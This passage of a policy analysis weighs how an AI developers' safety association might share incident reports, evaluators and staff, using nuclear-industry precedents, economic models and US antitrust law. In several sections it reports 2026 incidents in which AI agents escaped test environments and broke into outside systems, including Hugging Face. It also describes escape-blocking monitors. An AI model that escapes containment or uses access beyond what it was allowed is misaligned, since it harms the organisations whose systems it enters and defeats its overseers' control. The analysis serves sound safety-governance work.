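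Staff loans are harder to arrange. A nuclear engineer on loan may learn a better way to maintain a pump, and the host loses little if she takes the idea home. An AI researcher on loan might see how a rival trains its next model, and he would still know it when he went home, even if he tried not to use it. The host might also hire him, and the lender would lose one of its best people to a competitor.

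The companies could keep returning employees off related work for a cooling-off period. Brundage and colleagues recommend such periods for people who move between AI companies and auditors. If the host's methods remain valuable secrets for six months, the cooling-off period should last about as long. A three-month loan would then keep an employee from his usual work for nine months, and few developers would lend a leading researcher on those terms.

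Developers would find it easier to lend experts to the association itself, especially for work on securing buildings, containing agents or responding to break-ins. An expert can help with much of this without learning how the host trains its models. The association could also employ permanent experts, as INPO does, though it would have to compete with its own members' salaries.

### Could embedded evaluators do the same job?

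In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, Anthropic has given laptops, office space and access to internal tools to six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR can publish its own assessments, and Anthropic can ask it to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data and details of its models' structure.

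OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will place six people inside OpenAI for four months, a total of two working years. INPO's loaned employees provide about 60 working years every year. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI had promised. For example, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently.

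An embedded evaluator could do some of what a good visiting expert does at a nuclear plant, such as watching how people work and noticing problems they no longer see. METR has worked on trial risk assessments with five of the FMF's six members, so its staff may recognise a mistake they have already seen at another company.

The developers are nervous about this kind of experience. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the negotiations as saying the companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to rivals. The parties were discussing whether company employees should watch the evaluators work, and whether to bar an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. Such a bar would protect secrets but slow the spread of useful lessons. Companies with these fears about independent researchers are unlikely to welcome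 reviewers who work for a rival.

Embedded evaluators also can't replace what a company gains by lending its staff. A nuclear utility that lends an employee gets back someone who has seen how others work. When METR studies Anthropic, Anthropic's rivals learn only what METR publishes, and companies outside any association can read that too. Evaluators would also lose some independence if they helped design safeguards they later had to judge. They are therefore a better substitute for peer review than for support missions.

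Evaluators depend on employees who will talk to them. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, but OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, other employees may now be more careful about what they say to outsiders.

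An association could choose the evaluators and pay them from members' dues. Anthropic's first choice as an embedded evaluator was Faculty, part of the consulting company Accenture. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although it already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but not every evaluator can afford to do the same.

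Outsiders would have more reason to trust an evaluator whom the developer hadn't chosen. The developer would give up some control in return, so *c* would rise along with *a*. A company that already hosts METR might see little need for another evaluator from the association.

The table compares the five benefits for an association with only a few frontier developers as members.

| Benefit | Who would supply it | How fast it loses value | How easily it leaks | Does it grow with membership? | Could a developer get it alone? |
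|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat intelligence | Members, governments and security companies | Days for addresses, months for methods | Fairly easily, and hackers can then adapt | Yes, but most of the gain comes early | Much of it |
| Incident and near-miss data | Members | Months for faults in a model, years for lessons about containment | Major incidents easily, near misses less so | Yes, if members report frankly | Not rivals' private reports |
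| Safety research | Members and researchers they fund | Slowly for general methods | Very easily once published | Yes, through shared costs and more models to test | Most of it, except tests on rivals' unreleased models |
| Secret test sets | Specialists and governments | As models improve, or at once after a leak | More easily with each company that holds a copy | Costs fall, but the risk of a leak rises | Yes, at a higher price |
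| Expert help and loaned staff | The association's own staff, members and outside specialists | Slowly for security skills, within months for training methods | Easily, because people remember what they see | Yes, until too many members need help at once | Yes for hired experts, rarely for rivals' staff |

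## Do the leading AI developers gain enough to stay?

The developer with the strongest models will often run into new kinds of failure first, so it would probably teach an association's other members more than it learned from them. Its reports would also show how far ahead it was. If it warned that a new model had got out of a test environment that had contained all the earlier ones, its rivals would learn about both the danger and the model's abilities. Operators of strong nuclear plants lend experts to weak ones, but they rarely have to worry that the borrower will overtake them and win their customers.

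### An example with three firms

Suppose three members together discover 100 safety lessons a year. Each lesson is worth $0.2 million to every other member that receives it, and disclosing it costs the member that discovered it $0.1 million, mostly through lost secrets.

| Firm | Lessons disclosed | Lessons received | Value received ($ million) | Cost of disclosure ($ million) | Net gain ($ million) |
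|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 60 | 40 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Second | 25 | 75 | 15 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| Third | 15 | 85 | 17 | 1.5 | 15.5 |

The leader supplies 60% of the lessons and gets less than 7% of the total gain. Membership still leaves it $2 million better off, so it should stay, but the margin is small. It would do better to leave if disclosing a lesson cost more than about $133,000, or if it could learn more than a quarter of the other firms' lessons without being a member.

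If the leader left, the second firm's gain would fall to $0.5 million and the third's to $3.5 million. Together they would lose $24 million, so they could afford to offer the leader a lot to stay.

The leader would gain the most, $8 million, if it stayed and disclosed nothing. The voluntary agreement of the Frontier Model Forum (FMF) allows this, so the leading developers' continued membership doesn't show that they would accept compulsory reporting.

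A leader may also expect to need help later. If it has a 30% chance of falling behind next year, and is then equally likely to be second or third, its expected gain for that year is $5.6 million.

### Two economic models

Economists studied a similar problem in the early 2000s, when the US government was encouraging companies to exchange warnings about hackers. Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, modelled two firms that each decide how much to spend on security. Firm 1 chooses its spending, x₁, to minimise

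P(x₁, θ₂x₂) × L₁ + x₁

P is the chance of a breach and L₁ is what a breach would cost the firm. The other firm spends x₂ and shares a fraction θ₂ of what it learns.

In the simplest version of the model, information from the other firm works like extra spending. Suppose each firm would spend $10 million alone, and each shares half of what it learns. Each then spends $6.67 million and receives information equivalent to another $3.33 million of spending, so both are as safe as before for a third less money.

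But firm 1 can save more by sharing nothing. Firm 2 then has to spend the full $10 million to stay as safe, and half of that spending still benefits firm 1, so firm 1 needs to spend only $5 million. Firm 2 has the same incentive, and if both stop sharing, they are back to spending $10 million each. Gordon and colleagues prove that this is the only equilibrium unless somebody adds an incentive to share.

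The result arises because a firm that receives help spends less on security, and so has less to teach in return. The model leaves out any cost of disclosure and any help it gives a competitor, so the result doesn't depend on either. The model also assumes that a breach at one firm doesn't affect the other's profits. If customers moved to the rival after a breach, firms would have even less reason to share, but they would have more reason if a breach at one discredited both.

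Gordon and colleagues cite some evidence that companies were reluctant to share. In a 2002 survey, about 48% of respondents said their company notified nobody after a security incident, and fewer than 10% said it notified one of the industry centres set up to exchange warnings.

Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, reached a more hopeful result by including customers. Their two firms sell competing products. They first choose how much to invest in security and how much to share, and then set their prices. Demand for firm 1's product shifts by

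B₁ = t₁ − et₂ + dt₂s₂ − g(s₁, s₂)

Here t is a firm's investment in security and s is the fraction of its security information it shares. The second term covers customers who switch to firm 2 because it has invested more. The third term is the extra confidence customers have in firm 1 because firm 2 shares information with it. The cost of leaks is g.

When firm 1 shares, customers trust firm 2 more, so firm 2 can raise its price. Firm 1 can then raise its own price too and recover some of what it gave away. This matters most when the products are close substitutes, because a price war would be most damaging there. Gal-Or and Ghose therefore find that firms share more in more competitive industries. They also find that larger firms have more reason to share, since they gain on more sales.

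These results hold only if *d* is positive, meaning that customers know about the sharing and trust the recipient more because of it. If *d* is negative, neither firm shares anything. The FMF has published so little about its exchange that few customers could judge whether it makes a model safer.

If security costs grow with sales, companies have less incentive to share what they learn, because a shared lesson can lower a rival's costs and let it cut its prices. An AI developer that runs a safety filter on every request has costs of this kind. If it shared a way to make the filter cheaper, a rival could use it to charge less.

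In Gal-Or and Ghose's main model, both firms are equally good at using the information they receive. A model with unequal firms would describe a leading AI developer better. Gal-Or and Ghose mention a preliminary finding that the more efficient firm may then have less reason to share, but they left a full analysis for later.

### What the leader gets back

The example probably undervalues some of the lessons the leader receives. The developer with the best model has more to lose from theft, and perhaps more users to protect, so a warning about an attack may be worth more to it than to the others. The warnings about copying that Hindustan Times described are an example, because a copier gains most from the strongest models. If 15 of the 40 lessons the leader receives concern such attacks and are worth $0.6 million each, its net gain rises from $2 million to $8 million.

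Attacks also often carry over from one model to another, so a weaker developer might see an attack before the leader does, particularly if attackers practise on easier targets. Being the main target makes warnings more valuable to the leader. But if attackers usually try the leader first, it will send most of the warnings, and many of those it receives will come too late.

The leader could also suffer from an accident at another company. Suppose a serious accident would bring restrictions that cost the leader $1 billion, and sharing the leader's 60 lessons lowers the yearly chance of one by half a percentage point. That reduction is worth another $5 million a year to the leader. A leader that supplies most of the lessons would noticeably raise the risk by withdrawing, whereas a single nuclear station would not.

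Regulators sometimes look at the whole industry after incidents at a few companies. According to *Incumbent Advantage*, from the newsletter AI Central, the Federal Trade Commission is investigating how OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies disclose incidents and contain their agents. This is only weak evidence that one company's accident harms another, because OpenAI and Anthropic had each had their own incidents.

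Fear of restrictions also gives a leading developer more reason to warn its rivals than to belong to an association. The developer could call them about the most dangerous problems without being a member, and keep its other lessons to itself.

### Who knew what in 2026

The incidents of 2026 involved two kinds of failure. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Earlier in the year, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google had entered outside organisations' systems during tests with Irregular, a contractor all four used. The models had been told they had no internet access, but the test environment was misconfigured and gave them access.

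The Indian Express' *How do you safely test 'superhuman' AI models?* reports that Irregular had roughly 45 employees. Developers with far more money had relied on the same small company and ended up with the same problem. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* traces all of its customers' disclosures to one issue in a single test scenario, which the company says it fixed before the first disclosure.

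| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| April and May | Models from four developers enter outside systems during Irregular's tests |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the separate Hugging Face break-in |
| 27 July | Anthropic informs Irregular and the three organisations its models had entered |
| Late July | Irregular informs the developers concerned |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses its incidents to the public |
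| 5 August | Meta confirms that its model hacked another company |
| By 7 August | OpenAI's incident with Irregular is public |
| 18 September | Google's incidents become public |

The State of AI dates Anthropic's earliest incidents to April, while Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, puts the incidents in May.

No developer is known to have noticed the problem before July, so an association would have had no warning to pass on for the first two or three months. Anthropic found its three incidents, which involved six test runs, only by reviewing 141,006 past runs. If it had noticed the April incidents at once and told Irregular, other developers' tests in May might have been safe. At that stage, better checking of test records would have helped more than a faster way to share warnings.

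A rival's warning did help in July. Anthropic has said it began its review in response to OpenAI's disclosure, and it informed Irregular six days after that disclosure. Anthropic also writes in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that OpenAI's account made clear that Anthropic should strengthen the barriers around its tests as well.

So one leading developer learned something important from another. The warning also led Anthropic to do more safety work, whereas firms in Gordon and colleagues' model respond to help by spending less. If warnings often have this effect, a developer that shares may get more useful lessons back, which weakens the argument for withholding.

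However, OpenAI had published its warning, so Anthropic could have acted on it without belonging to an association. A private exchange might have added technical detail, but it could hardly have provided the basic news much sooner unless OpenAI had understood the incident earlier.

After Irregular informed its customers, they took up to seven weeks to all tell the public. Martin (2026) reported in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* that on 7 August the company declined to say whether the problem had affected anyone else. Irregular later explained that it had waited for all the affected customers to comment publicly before releasing its own account. An association might have told other members sooner that the problem was more widespread than it looked. But Irregular had already fixed it by then, so the news would have been most useful to developers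 whose other contractors might have made the same mistake.

Irregular also did part of an association's job when it informed the developers concerned. A shared contractor can notice that several rivals have the same problem, though it can also cause the problem. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that a testing company should be able to tell customers, months later, whether their tests used a faulty setup. An association could ask all its members to put this requirement in their contracts, but a leading developer could demand it on its own.

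The incidents also suggest that the leaders are closer together than the example assumes, since four developers ran into the same problem within a month or two. If the firms in the example had contributed 40, 40 and 20 lessons, each of the top two would have gained $8 million.

### Giving the leader more

The association could credit members for the lessons they contribute. Suppose each recipient pays the lesson's owner $60,000. With two recipients, the owner earns $120,000 from a lesson that costs $100,000 to disclose, so it no longer gains by withholding the lesson.

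| Firm | Net gain without payments ($ million) | Net gain with payments ($ million) | Net gain if the leader leaves ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 2 | 6.8 | 0 |
| Second | 12.5 | 11 | 0.5 |
| Third | 15.5 | 12.2 | 3.5 |

The two smaller contributors pay more than they earn, but they are still far better off than if the leader left. Lessons are hard to price because a buyer can't judge one before seeing it, and no longer needs to pay after seeing it. Members might also split one lesson into three reports to earn more. The association's staff could grade the reports, though members would probably argue about the grades.

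A discount on dues would be simpler but might be too small. Even if the leader's dues were as high as INPO's average in 2007, waiving them would cover only half of its $6 million disclosure cost. The association could also give large contributors priority access to its shared security experts.

Gordon and colleagues suggest making each firm pay for the other's losses and giving each a fixed subsidy equal to the losses expected if both shared information fully and spent the right amount on security. Suppose a breach would cost a rival $50 million and has a 2% yearly chance under full sharing. The firm receives a subsidy of $1 million a year and pays $50 million if the breach happens. If it withholds information and the chance rises to 4%, it loses $1 million a year on average. This gives firms the right incentive, but the association would have to know every firm's risks and losses, and no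 developer is likely to agree to pay for a rival's disaster.

A developer can often explain how to prevent a failure without describing everything its model did. After its incidents, Anthropic built an automatic monitor that blocks a model's attempt to escape from a test, ends the task and alerts a person. Other developers could build something similar without learning how good Claude is at escaping.

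Suppose leaving out the details halves the cost of disclosure to $50,000 a lesson but reduces its value to each recipient from $200,000 to $160,000. The leader's gain rises from $2 million to $3.4 million, but the three firms' combined gain falls from $30 million to $27 million. Some lessons would lose much more than a fifth of their value. A recipient that doesn't know what a model did may not realise how urgent the fix is, and a warning about a dangerous new ability makes little sense if the ability is left out.

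The association must also keep the details it receives confidential. Gal-Or and Ghose describe a security company, Next Generation Software Services, that stopped working with a government-sponsored reporting centre in 2003, claiming that the centre had passed the company's reports of weaknesses to third parties, including potential competitors. If an AI association lost its largest contributor this way, it would lose much of its value to the other members.

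WANO already guarantees the largest member in each region a place on its governing board. An AI association could go further and give members votes in proportion to the lessons they contribute, but the leader in the example would then have 60% of the votes and could decide everything. If votes were proportional to the square root of each member's contribution, the leader would have about 47% and would need another member's support.

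A leading developer might value influence over the rules more than any lessons it could learn, since it could favour standards it already meets. Others might object for that reason, and 李 reports similar fears about the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). A safer arrangement would give large contributors extra votes on which failures to study, but give all members equal votes on standards that cost them money.

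A leader might also gain by publicly committing to share before the others do. In Gal-Or and Ghose's model, firms share more and earn more when one commits first, because its commitment gives the other a reason to share too. But the model has only two firms. With three, one rival might follow the leader while the other read the reports without sharing its own.

### Developers outside the FMF

Several important developers, including Elon Musk's xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek, are not among the FMF's six members. Nvidia, which also releases AI models, is not a member either.

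xAI's reasons are unclear. It did sign the White House accord in September, but that cost it little. AI Central points out that the accord has no enforcement mechanism and asks for controls that the signatories already have. xAI could also read what Anthropic and OpenAI published about their incidents without joining anything.

Nvidia has helped start an alliance of its own, with a planned exchange of incident reports. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg both opposed new AI regulation. 李 reports that their public opposition stalled a White House plan for a joint public and private regulator. Meta still belongs to the FMF, so a company can dislike regulation and yet join an exchange with few obligations.

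DeepSeek would have trouble joining even if it wanted to, because OpenAI has accused it of the kind of copying that some FMF members use the forum to detect. Most Chinese developers also release models that anyone can download and run. These developers can't fix copies that people have already downloaded, so a warning about a weakness is less useful to them after release.

Existing members may not want many newcomers anyway. Suppose that, in the example, each lesson the leader shares costs it $50,000 for every rival that reads it. The third firm's 15 lessons are worth $3 million to the leader, and letting that firm read the leader's 60 lessons costs the leader the same amount. The leader would rather keep out any firm with fewer than 15 lessons to offer, even though that firm might need the help most.

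## Does withholding safety information from nonmembers make the world less safe?

The information that makes a developer want to stay in an association could also prevent an accident at a company outside it. Companies have less reason to join if the association sends every warning to everyone, but if only members get the warnings, outsiders are left with flaws they might have fixed. Some outsiders may have stayed out because they didn't want anyone to inspect them.

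### A break-even example

Suppose an association has five member developers and one other developer is outside it. Lacking the association's information raises the outsider's annual risk of a serious accident by one percentage point. An accident does the same harm whichever company causes it. Members take more care because they would lose the information if the association expelled them. To offset the outsider's added risk, that extra care must lower the members' combined annual risk by one percentage point, or an average of 0.2 points each.

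In general, if N members each cut their risk by r, and withholding adds w to the risk of each of M outsiders, the policy lowers the total risk only if

r > w × M/N

| Members | Outsiders | Added risk per outsider (points) | Cut needed from each member (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 21 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |

The last row is roughly INPO's position if it expelled one of its 22 members. A small association with several outsiders needs each member to cut its risk by much more, which may not be possible. A developer whose yearly risk is already down to 0.15%, for example, can't cut it by 0.2 percentage points.

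Withholding reports from nonmembers deserves credit only for the extra care members take because they fear losing access, and for the value of any reports they would not have written for a wider audience. Members also become safer by reading one another's reports, but they would do that even if nonmembers could read the reports too.

An accident at the outsider may also do more or less harm than one at a member. If it would do half as much because the outsider's model is weaker, each member needs to cut its risk by only 0.1 points. If it would do three times as much, perhaps because the outsider releases models that it can't recall, the figure rises to 0.6 points.

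The full one-point increase applies only if the outsider would have acted on the information, and TEPCO failed to act on what it knew about tsunamis. A company that would act on only a quarter of the warnings loses much less when it stops getting them. The least careful outsiders may therefore be the least likely to use the information, even though they may need it most.

### Would the association really keep quiet?

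When members discover a serious flaw that the outsider probably shares, they have good reason to warn it. If an accident at the outsider would cost each member $1 billion in restrictions, as in the leader's case earlier, a warning that cuts the chance of an accident by one percentage point is worth $10 million to each member and costs almost nothing to send. The outsider can predict this, so it has little reason to fear missing the most important warnings.

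If the association promised never to warn outsiders, it would have to stay silent even when a warning could prevent an accident, and few executives would want to defend that promise after such an accident.

Urgent warnings are therefore a poor way to hold members. Outsiders would get them anyway, so they count as spillover in the condition for staying. The invented company from earlier had $14 million a year of members-only benefits and an exclusion loss of $3 million. If the association would give $3 million of those benefits to everyone anyway, the company would lose nothing by being expelled.

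The threat to withhold is more believable for a tool that makes testing cheaper or an analysis of minor failures over the past year. Members feel no urgent need to send these to an outsider, because going without them is unlikely to cause an accident soon.

The first public warning of the break-in at Hugging Face came from the company itself. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July 2026, before it knew that OpenAI's agents were responsible, and published a technical timeline 11 days later. An association of developers could not have restricted that information to its members, because Hugging Face had its own users to protect.

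But companies don't always warn others quickly. Irregular's customers took up to seven weeks to disclose their incidents. Embarrassment can outweigh the wish to warn, so outsiders can't count on hearing in time.

An association could agree in advance that members will warn every affected developer, including nonmembers, within, say, 48 hours of finding a flaw likely to cause serious harm elsewhere. It could then no longer threaten to withhold these warnings from nonmembers, but it probably couldn't have carried out that threat anyway. The deadline would also stop an embarrassed member from delaying.

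### How nuclear power avoids most of the conflict

According to the IAEA, every organisation that operates a nuclear power plant belongs to WANO, so restricting event reports to members deprives no operator of them. If the threat of expulsion works, WANO never has to expel anyone, and nobody becomes less safe. Some AI developers would be outside a new association from the start, so withholding safety information from them would do harm immediately.

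An expelled American utility would still hear about serious events. Plants must notify the NRC of significant events within one, four or eight hours, depending on the event, and send written reports on many of them within 60 days. The NRC publishes most of this material. It also sends operators notices about problems that could affect other plants, as it did a week after workers found the cavity at Davis-Besse.

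The NRC skipped some notices when INPO had already alerted the industry. This was reasonable while every plant belonged to INPO, but a plant outside it could have missed those warnings unless the NRC changed its practice.

Operators outside WANO can also get safety information through the International Reporting System for Operating Experience, which the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency run for governments. National authorities can pass on what they learn from other countries to their own operators. The full reports are confidential, though the two agencies publish summaries. An operator outside WANO would depend on its government for the contents of the full reports, but it would not have to pay WANO's dues to get them.

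Losing expert visits and reports of smaller failures would still hurt an expelled operator, but it would be less dangerous than never hearing about a stuck valve that could cause a meltdown.

AI developers have no public system comparable to the NRC's, which protects nonmembers because the agency both collects reports and shares the lessons from them. The Frontier Model Forum describes incident reporting as typically going one way, from companies to an authority, and a government that only collects reports doesn't warn other developers.

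US officials have taken some steps in this direction. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for coordinating on cybersecurity problems that AI discovers. The same month, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to create a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents, as Lau and colleagues note. Gold Eagle might help with a flaw in widely used software, but it isn't obviously the place to report that a company's staff ignored an alarm.

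### Releasing information in tiers

An association doesn't have to choose one audience for everything it knows about a failure. Imagine that an agent escapes from a test environment through a flaw in common software. The association could divide what it learns into three parts:

- Every developer that might have the flaw, and the company that makes the software, get an urgent warning that explains how to detect and block the escape.
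- Members get the full analysis, including what the agent's supervisors missed, and a tool for searching their old test records for similar attempts.
- A few vetted specialists get the working attack code, so that they can check whether the repair stops it.

Sending the warning to every affected developer is different from publishing it, because attackers also read public warnings and the software's maker may need a few days to fix the flaw.

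Cybersecurity teams already label information in a similar way, using the Traffic Light Protocol. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the protocol. The current version has these labels, shown here with invented examples.

| Label | Who may see the information | Example from the escape |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | Anyone | Advice to check that test environments are really offline |
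| Green | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | Signs that an agent has used the flaw |
| Amber | People who need it in the recipient's organisation and among its clients | How to protect customers who run similar agents |
| Amber+Strict | People who need it in the recipient's organisation only | The full analysis of what went wrong |
| Red | Only the individuals who receive it | The working attack code |

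The supplier of the information chooses the label, and recipients must ask the supplier before sharing it more widely than the label allows. The labels are not legally binding in themselves. People follow them largely because those who don't can expect to receive less information in the future.

The protocol leaves open who belongs to the "community" that can receive information labeled green. An AI association could define it as its members or as every frontier developer. Under the narrower definition, a label meant for security would make access to that information a benefit of membership.

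The Frontier Model Forum plans to pilot voluntary sharing with nonmembers, starting with other frontier AI companies, according to its *Progress Update*. It also wants to give the wider field tools that are too sensitive to publish. Its stated aim is to raise the baseline of safety knowledge across the industry, so it presumably regards helping outsiders as a success, whereas an association that relied on exclusion would regard it as a leak.

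Obvious candidates for the pilot include xAI (also called SpaceXAI), start-ups and smaller companies, none of which belongs to the FMF, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*. If they could get the warnings without paying or contributing, they might never join. The FMF could ask them to share their own discoveries in return, which would be a small burden and would enlarge the pool.

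### What tiered release would cost

Tiered release gives up some of the association's hold on its members. In the invented association, suppose the $14 million of members-only benefits divides like this:

| Part | Yearly value to the company ($ million) | Risk that withholding adds to the outsider (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent warnings | 2 | 0.7 |
| Analysis and tools | 9 | 0.2 |
| Hazardous material | 3 | 0.1 |
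| Total | 14 | 1.0 |

If the association sends the urgent warnings to everyone and withholds only the rest, the risk it adds to the outsider falls from 1 point to 0.3. The five members would then offset that added risk by cutting their own risks by only 0.06 points each.

But the company's exclusion loss falls from $3 million to $1 million. The company still does better to stay, though it has more reason to cheat. Under van 't Veld and Kotchen's condition for honesty, the association would now need at least a 31% chance of catching it each year, up from 13%. The association would have to inspect members more thoroughly or offer them another benefit.

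If the association also gave the hazardous material to every vetted nonmember, and the company could pass the vetting, the company would be $2 million a year better off outside. The association could make membership the better deal again by charging nonmembers more than $2 million a year for the material. A university laboratory couldn't pay that much, so the association might charge only commercial developers.

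### Whom does the secrecy protect?

Some information, such as the answers to a test about biological weapons, should stay secret because it would help an attacker. The decision to share it should depend on whether the recipient needs it and can protect it. Membership is a poor guide to either, since a member with weak security is a worse place to keep the answers than a biosafety laboratory that has never joined.

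Other information is secret only because members pay for it. A tool for checking that a test environment is offline is hard to misuse, so withholding it from a careful outsider protects nobody. The secrecy may still be justified if the income or the discipline makes members safer by enough to outweigh the harm to outsiders. The association should then have to defend the secrecy on those grounds, not by claiming that disclosure would be dangerous.

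One way to tell them apart is to imagine a nonmember with good security and a real use for the information. If the association would refuse to share it only because that company hadn't joined, the secrecy rewards members.

It is harder to tell whether withholding information to encourage candour makes the world less safe. If confidentiality makes INPO's reviews franker, it protects the public indirectly. An association can often release the lesson without the names, although anonymity is hard to preserve among six developers.

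The people who decide what is too hazardous to share would also have an interest in keeping members' benefits exclusive. The FMF's judgement that some tools are too sensitive to publish is plausible, but outsiders can't check it. An association could let specialists who don't depend on its dues review these decisions. It could also set expiry dates for the restrictions, because a jailbreak that no longer works on any model in use is much less dangerous.

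### When competition law limits exclusion

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against anticompetitive agreements, bars companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements, such as price-fixing, without studying their effects in detail. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Two Supreme Court cases show how these rules apply to a group that excludes a competitor.

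In *Associated Press v. United States* (1945), the club was a news agency that more than 1,200 newspapers owned together. Its bylaws barred members from selling its news to nonmembers and let a member make it difficult and expensive for a local rival to join. The Supreme Court upheld an order against these restrictions, even though newspapers could buy news from other agencies. Associated Press had to stop letting members use its admission rules against their competitors, but it did not have to give its news to everyone.

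The association fared better in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery* (1985). About 100 office supply retailers ran a cooperative that bought goods wholesale, and they expelled a member without a hearing. The expelled retailer could still buy from the cooperative at the same prices but no longer received a share of its profits. The Court held that the expulsion was not automatically illegal, even without a hearing. It observed that a cooperative needs reasonable rules to work. The expulsion would be automatically illegal only if the cooperative had market power or controlled something essential to effective competition.

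A young AI association would resemble the stationers if developers could manage without it. If it came to hold the only full record of how frontier models fail, it would look more like Associated Press. When a benefit is valuable enough that the threat of losing it disciplines members, a court is also more likely to find that expulsion harms competition.

The association could reduce the legal risk by admitting any developer that meets published standards and by not letting competitors veto an application. In the example of three firms, the leader wanted to exclude anyone with fewer than 15 lessons to offer. If the association allowed this, the excluded firm would have a strong argument from the Associated Press case. A hearing and continued access to urgent warnings would also make an expulsion easier to defend, even if the law doesn't always require them.

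Claiming that exclusion makes the public safer may not be enough to defend it under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. An AI association would do better to argue that it expels members who leak or withhold reports because members can't exchange reports successfully otherwise.

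### Do developers need a waiver to cooperate?

Fear of antitrust law may also stop developers from sharing information with anyone. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), replied that in his personal opinion everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both regulation and an antitrust exemption, as The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

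OpenAI said it didn't need a waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Stanley Woodward, who heads antitrust enforcement at the Department of Justice, said on 17 September that the administration was considering new guidance but that no frontier developer had asked for a meeting (Nylen, 2026, *US Weighs Antitrust Guidance on AI Safety, Top DOJ Official Says*). By 7 October, companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown (Koenig, 2026, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

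Part of the disagreement comes from treating information sharing and agreements to slow development as the same activity. In 2014 the FTC and the Department of Justice said that properly designed exchanges of technical information about cyber threats were unlikely to break antitrust law. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes that statement as a useful model for sharing AI vulnerabilities, but not necessarily for agreements about release dates or the pace of development. An agreement among rivals to release models more slowly looks much more like a restriction on output. An association that exchanged incident reports would mostly need to share information, so its legal position should be stronger than the argument about a slowdown suggests.

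Even so, company lawyers may be cautious. Just Security quotes Meserole's testimony that FMF members took a "fairly conservative approach" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". This is consistent with the earlier report that three members were exchanging information to detect copying, since detecting it comes before countering it. The article's writers are hardly neutral, because they had drafted a similar legislative proposal through an institute that advised on the bill they support.

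They argue for legislation because agency guidance doesn't bind private plaintiffs or settle claims under state law. On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google for allegedly agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and treats the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. The allegations concern the pace of improvement, not threat reports, but a cautious lawyer might still advise a company to say less to its rivals.

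Guidance can also be slow or temporary. In July 2026, the Justice Department relaunched a programme that tells companies in advance whether the department intends to challenge their plans. Four weeks later, it withdrew a letter it had issued under the programme in 1987 (Lent and Schwartz, 2026, *DOJ Revives Business Review Letters, Then Withdraws One*).

Most of the unnamed antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) nevertheless opposed a formal exemption, and many preferred guidance. One warned that industries had long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. The Chamber asked about slowing or coordinating releases, so the answers apply less directly to ordinary threat sharing.

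The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July, would protect companies that share information about serious AI security risks or help each other with them, if they do so in good faith and almost entirely for that purpose. It would also protect agreements to delay a model, but only if the companies first give the Justice Department written notice. In either case, companies that were sued would have to prove their purpose. In September, Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety* relayed a report from one unnamed person that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill.

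The bill protects information sharing but not boycotts. An association could therefore rely on it to exchange warnings, but probably not to defend an agreement to cut off a rival. A court might also ask whether members who withheld information to put pressure on outsiders were acting almost entirely for security.

Another clause is close to the break-even test. Under it, the government could obtain an injunction against companies that violated antitrust law, even if they had a genuine security purpose, by showing that their conduct was likely to increase AI security risks overall. For example, if withholding raised the outsider's risk by one point and lowered each of the five members' risks by 0.1, the total would rise by half a point. Those numbers are invented, and the government would need real estimates, which would be hard to produce.

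## Can regulators and buyers make membership worth more?

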